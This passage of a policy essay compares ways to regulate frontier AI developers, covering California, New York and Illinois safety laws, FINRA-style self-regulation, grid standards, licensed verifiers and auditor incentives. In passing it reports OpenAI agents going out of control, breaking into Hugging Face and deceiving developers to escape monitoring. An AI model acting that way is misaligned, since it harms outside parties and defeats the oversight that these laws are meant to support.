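| Publish-and-follow law | The developer | Usually nobody; in Illinois, an outside auditor from 2028 | Mainly the state attorney general | The developer promises very little |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with a public agency's approval | The body's examiners | The body, or the agency if the body doesn't act | The body protects its members and the agency trusts it too much |
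| Licensed verifiers | Private verifiers, within goals the government sets | The verifier | The verifier withdraws its approval; the government can close the verifier | Verifiers win clients by being lenient |
| Licensed engineers | A professional licensing board | The engineer who signs the report | The board | The engineer can't check enough of the work |

### State laws that hold developers to their own rules

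California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger companies must publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment.

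A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the figure of 50 people.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not limit how much of that risk the developer may take. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but it doesn't have to meet any particular one. If engineers agreed on a good biological test, a developer would not have to use it, although anyone reading its framework might notice the omission.

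When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, from March 2026, is closer to California's law. It adopts California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

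Illinois followed in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state went significantly further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required audits, according to Lawfare.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
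| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general |

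New York gives developers one-fifth as long as California does to report an incident, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law. However, California allows only 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois developers must regularly send the state's emergency agency a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large.

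One incident could therefore require reports to three states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports.

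New York can keep up with the technology more easily than California because its financial regulator can write further rules without a new statute. Early drafts of California's SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power to revise the key definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

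### The first tests of SB 53

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and said it would give each new model a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

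OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had become most obvious since the Hugging Face break-in.

The accusation shows that compulsory publication can let an outsider with no access to the company compare a promise with a later document. However, the Midas Project could see the problem only because the tiers were missing. If OpenAI had published false tiers, the two documents would have matched.

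California did sue OpenAI, but over the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November and accused the company of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

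The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. SB 53 covers this kind of conduct, but the complaint's heading cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state may have chosen those laws because they let a court order a company to change its behaviour, while SB 53 provides for a fine.

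SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two counts may define an incident differently, but the gap suggests that legal demands can uncover more than voluntary disclosure does, even when the state accuses the company of stonewalling.

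### Trust first, verify later

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the reasoning behind SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

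*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check that companies comply, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

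These positions overlap. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they describe SB 53 as a first step. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports and another has joined Anthropic, so government and industry are evidently recruiting from the same small group of experts.

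The invented report would test the "verify" half of the approach. In California, an employee who had seen the full results would be most likely to expose the false figure. SB 53 protects such an employee from retaliation and lets them sue if the company retaliates anyway. The attorney general could then fine the company up to $1 million for the false statement and perhaps up to another $1 million for breaking its framework.

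But the company saved $100 million by avoiding a month's delay. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals the cost of about seven hours' delay. The scandal might cost it far more in lost customers, but the state can't count on that. SB 53 also gives the state no power to take the model off the market.

From 2028, an Illinois auditor who asked for every volunteer's score could find the lie without a whistleblower, but one who read only the company's summary would miss it. The audit also compares the company's conduct with its own framework, so a developer can avoid trouble by writing a vaguer one. A company that has promised only to "consider" its trial results would pass.

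California may soon go further. In November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory third-party oversight and emergency shutdown powers, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had itself asked the state in August to strengthen that law. The ASSURE Act, a bill introduced in December, would have the state assign evaluators to large developers and let the state's emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release.

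Congress could override state laws on developing AI models, and a bipartisan draft described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* would do so for three years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* instead presents the state laws as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that a federal law could build on.

### Brokers who regulate one another

American brokerage firms help write their own rules, but a firm must join the body that enforces them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), before it can trade securities for customers. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for frontier AI.

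A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. Members can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, but most of its directors must be independent of the industry.

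For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and make every developer above certain thresholds join an industry body. Thomas would use the Frontier Model Forum, which already includes most leading developers. The body could update a biological test immediately, though the agency could suspend the change. The body could also require a minimum period of testing or require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. Because membership would be compulsory, no American developer could gain an advantage over the others by skipping a test. Foreign developers could still do so unless the law also covered models sold in the United States.

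FINRA's history includes serious failures. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The dealers' own regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped the practice. The SEC then required the regulator to have more outsiders on its governing board.

Bernard Madoff's fraud is closer to the case of the false safety report. Madoff sent investors invented account statements for years while running a brokerage that belonged to FINRA. An outside analyst repeatedly warned the SEC, but in 2009 its inspector general found that the agency's investigators had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff had made the trades.

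An AI examiner could avoid that mistake by collecting the volunteers' scores directly from the laboratory that ran the trial. The examiner could also repeat the trial, since a model, unlike a past trade, can be tested again. The developer would have to preserve the exact version it had tested, and the examiner would have to confirm that customers were using that version. If the second result was near 30, the body could suspend the model. If the body did nothing, Thomas would let the agency sue.

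A body with a dozen members would be easier to watch than one with 3,000. But each member would be powerful, and Thomas would give each a seat on the board. A developer might hesitate to vote for a harsh penalty if it expected to be investigated next.

The Constitution also limits how much public power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC reviewed the decision. An industry body for AI might face a similar limit in an emergency, so the supervising agency would need its own power to suspend a model immediately.

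### How grid standards became law

Voluntary engineering standards can become compulsory while engineers go on writing them, as happened in the American electricity industry. Before 2005, utilities followed reliability standards from an industry council, but no one could fine a utility for breaking them. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found several breaches of the standards.

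Congress responded in 2005 with a law that allowed compulsory standards. The council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts a standard with engineers from the industry, invites comments and puts it to a vote. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, with votes weighted so that no one type of company can dominate. The draft then goes to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and becomes binding once FERC approves it. A violation can cost more than $1 million a day.

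FERC can approve a draft standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular danger, but it can't write the standard itself. In 2013 gunmen attacked an electrical substation in California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security, and NERC submitted one about 11 weeks later. This was very quick compared with Europe's AI standards. The engineers had a fairly narrow subject and an order from an agency with authority over them.

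NERC was much slower to deal with cold weather. After a freeze in 2011 caused blackouts in Texas and nearby states, federal investigators recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, and NERC issued a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to millions of Texans, and more than 200 people died. Compulsory cold-weather standards took effect only in 2023. FERC had the legal power to order a standard much earlier, but the law did not require it to do so.

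A grid-style law for AI would let engineers design the biological trial and let a public agency make it compulsory. An auditor could then check the developer's trial against a fixed method that specified which volunteers to count. The managers in the invented case could no longer defend dropping the best performers as scientific judgment. The standard would also need a limit on the result, or the company could accurately report a result of 30 and still release the model.

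NERC checks utilities through audits and the utilities' own reports of violations. Neighbouring utilities also share wires and keep their own measurements, so one company's false account of a power failure may contradict another's. An AI body would lack this advantage because a developer's trial leaves records only with the developer and whoever ran it.

### What the Standards Authority lacks

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

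Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI).

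The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, and the plan stalled. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Li says Meta and many open-weight developers would probably stay out of the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that the authority's standards could still shut out competitors who did not help write them.

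Without a statute, the authority would lack what makes FINRA effective. No developer would have to join, and a member could leave after a bad report. No public agency could reject a weak rule or overturn an unfair penalty. The authority would also have less protection from antitrust claims than FINRA, whose legal status gives it some. The founders had not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

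The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that whether a FINRA-style body worked would depend on its design. Leaving out the government is one of the largest design choices.

In the hypothetical case, an auditor certified by the authority might well find the false figure. It might tell the authority, which could expel the developer, but the model would stay on sale. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the Joint Commitment could not stop the sale either.

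State law could partly fill this gap. If a developer promised in its SB 53 framework to follow the authority's technical standards, California could impose a small fine for breaking that promise. But the companies would still write the standards, with no one able to overrule them, and a developer could remove the promise from its next framework.

### Verifiers with a government licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, licenses private regulators, and requires each developer to hire one. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching that result, and the government can close any regulator that falls short.

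An elected government would thus decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that ISO and the EU Code leave to others. The result would be hard to measure, because although a government can count car crashes, it can't wait to count epidemics before judging a verifier. Thomas argues that officials would have to run their own tests to know whether the verifiers' results were valid, so they would end up repeating the verifiers' work.

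Dean Ball's 2025 paper on private governance proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that opted into a government-approved private body and met its standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers did with its models. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from such protection. A Californian bill, SB 813, contained a similar exchange. In the version Thomas described in April 2026, a state commission would license verification organisations, and their approval would give developers some legal benefits.

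The exchange gives companies a reason to accept a standard before any law compels them to. It would also give them certainty about liability, which SB 1047 did not. But victims would lose a chance of compensation. The protection is also most valuable to a careless developer, which has the most lawsuits to fear and therefore the strongest reason to look for a lenient verifier.

A simple calculation shows how competition could encourage leniency. Suppose a verifier has n clients, each worth the same amount, v. If it exposes the false report, the client leaves and the verifier loses v. If it hides the lie, there is a chance p that the government finds out and closes it, and it loses all its clients, worth n × v. Honesty pays only if:

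p × n × v > v, or p > 1/n

If two verifiers share 12 developers equally, each has six clients and does better by being honest once the chance of discovery is above about 17%. With six verifiers, each has two clients, and the chance must be above 50%. A verifier with only one client never gains by exposing it. More competition may produce better tests, but in this example it makes dishonest verifiers harder to deter.

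Ball's plan also gives careful developers a reason to demand strict checks, because every member of a private body would lose its legal protection if the government withdrew the body's approval. Thomas points out that this works poorly for bodies with few members. A government might also hesitate to strip legal protection from three honest developers because a fourth had lied.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Working with the state's environmental regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.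 The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Under this arrangement, the auditor in the calculation above would not lose a client by reporting truthfully. The ASSURE Act would come closer to this arrangement than the Illinois law, under which developers hire their own auditors. AI tests are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions, though a second team could rerun part of the biological trial.

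### Who audits the auditors?

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with financial accounting firms, whose history is a warning. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after overstating its profits.

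Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC supervises. The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The same law stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and had independent directors hire the auditor instead of managers. Lawmakers could copy these rules for AI fairly easily. An audit board could require auditors to obtain raw scores, confirm that the model tested was the one released, and report missing data.

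Such a standard would make it harder for an auditor to miss the false figure and easier to punish one who did. But accountants already had detailed rules on what counts as revenue, and the board could base its inspections on them. An AI audit board would have to begin with procedures for keeping and checking evidence, because experts still disagree about what much of that evidence means.

### Licensing AI engineers

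A legislature could also require a licensed engineer to sign each safety report, as civil engineers sign bridge plans. The managers in the invented case would then need a signature from an engineer who could lose their career over the missing volunteers. If the engineer refused, the managers would find it somewhat harder to get the report signed, because any replacement would run the same risk.

The United States introduced a national licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but the examiners dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most American states don't require a licence for engineers who work on their own employer's products, so software companies had little reason to ask for one. A licensing law for AI would have to remove that exemption.

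Around 2000, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing software engineers because it considered the field too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. That objection is stronger for frontier AI, since nobody yet has reliable methods that an exam could test. Large teams also build and test these models, so the person who signs off on one may never see the original test scores. A licensed firm's design for the Minneapolis bridge was approved with calculations missing, even though nobody had intended to deceive.

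The law could impose a narrower duty that requires no agreement on how to measure biological risk. It could make an AI company's chief executive certify that a safety report includes every relevant result the company found. American public companies have had a similar rule since 2002. Their chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. An AI law of this kind would put chief executives, who have the most to gain from an early release, at personal risk if results were left out, although a prosecutor would still have to prove that they knew about the omission.
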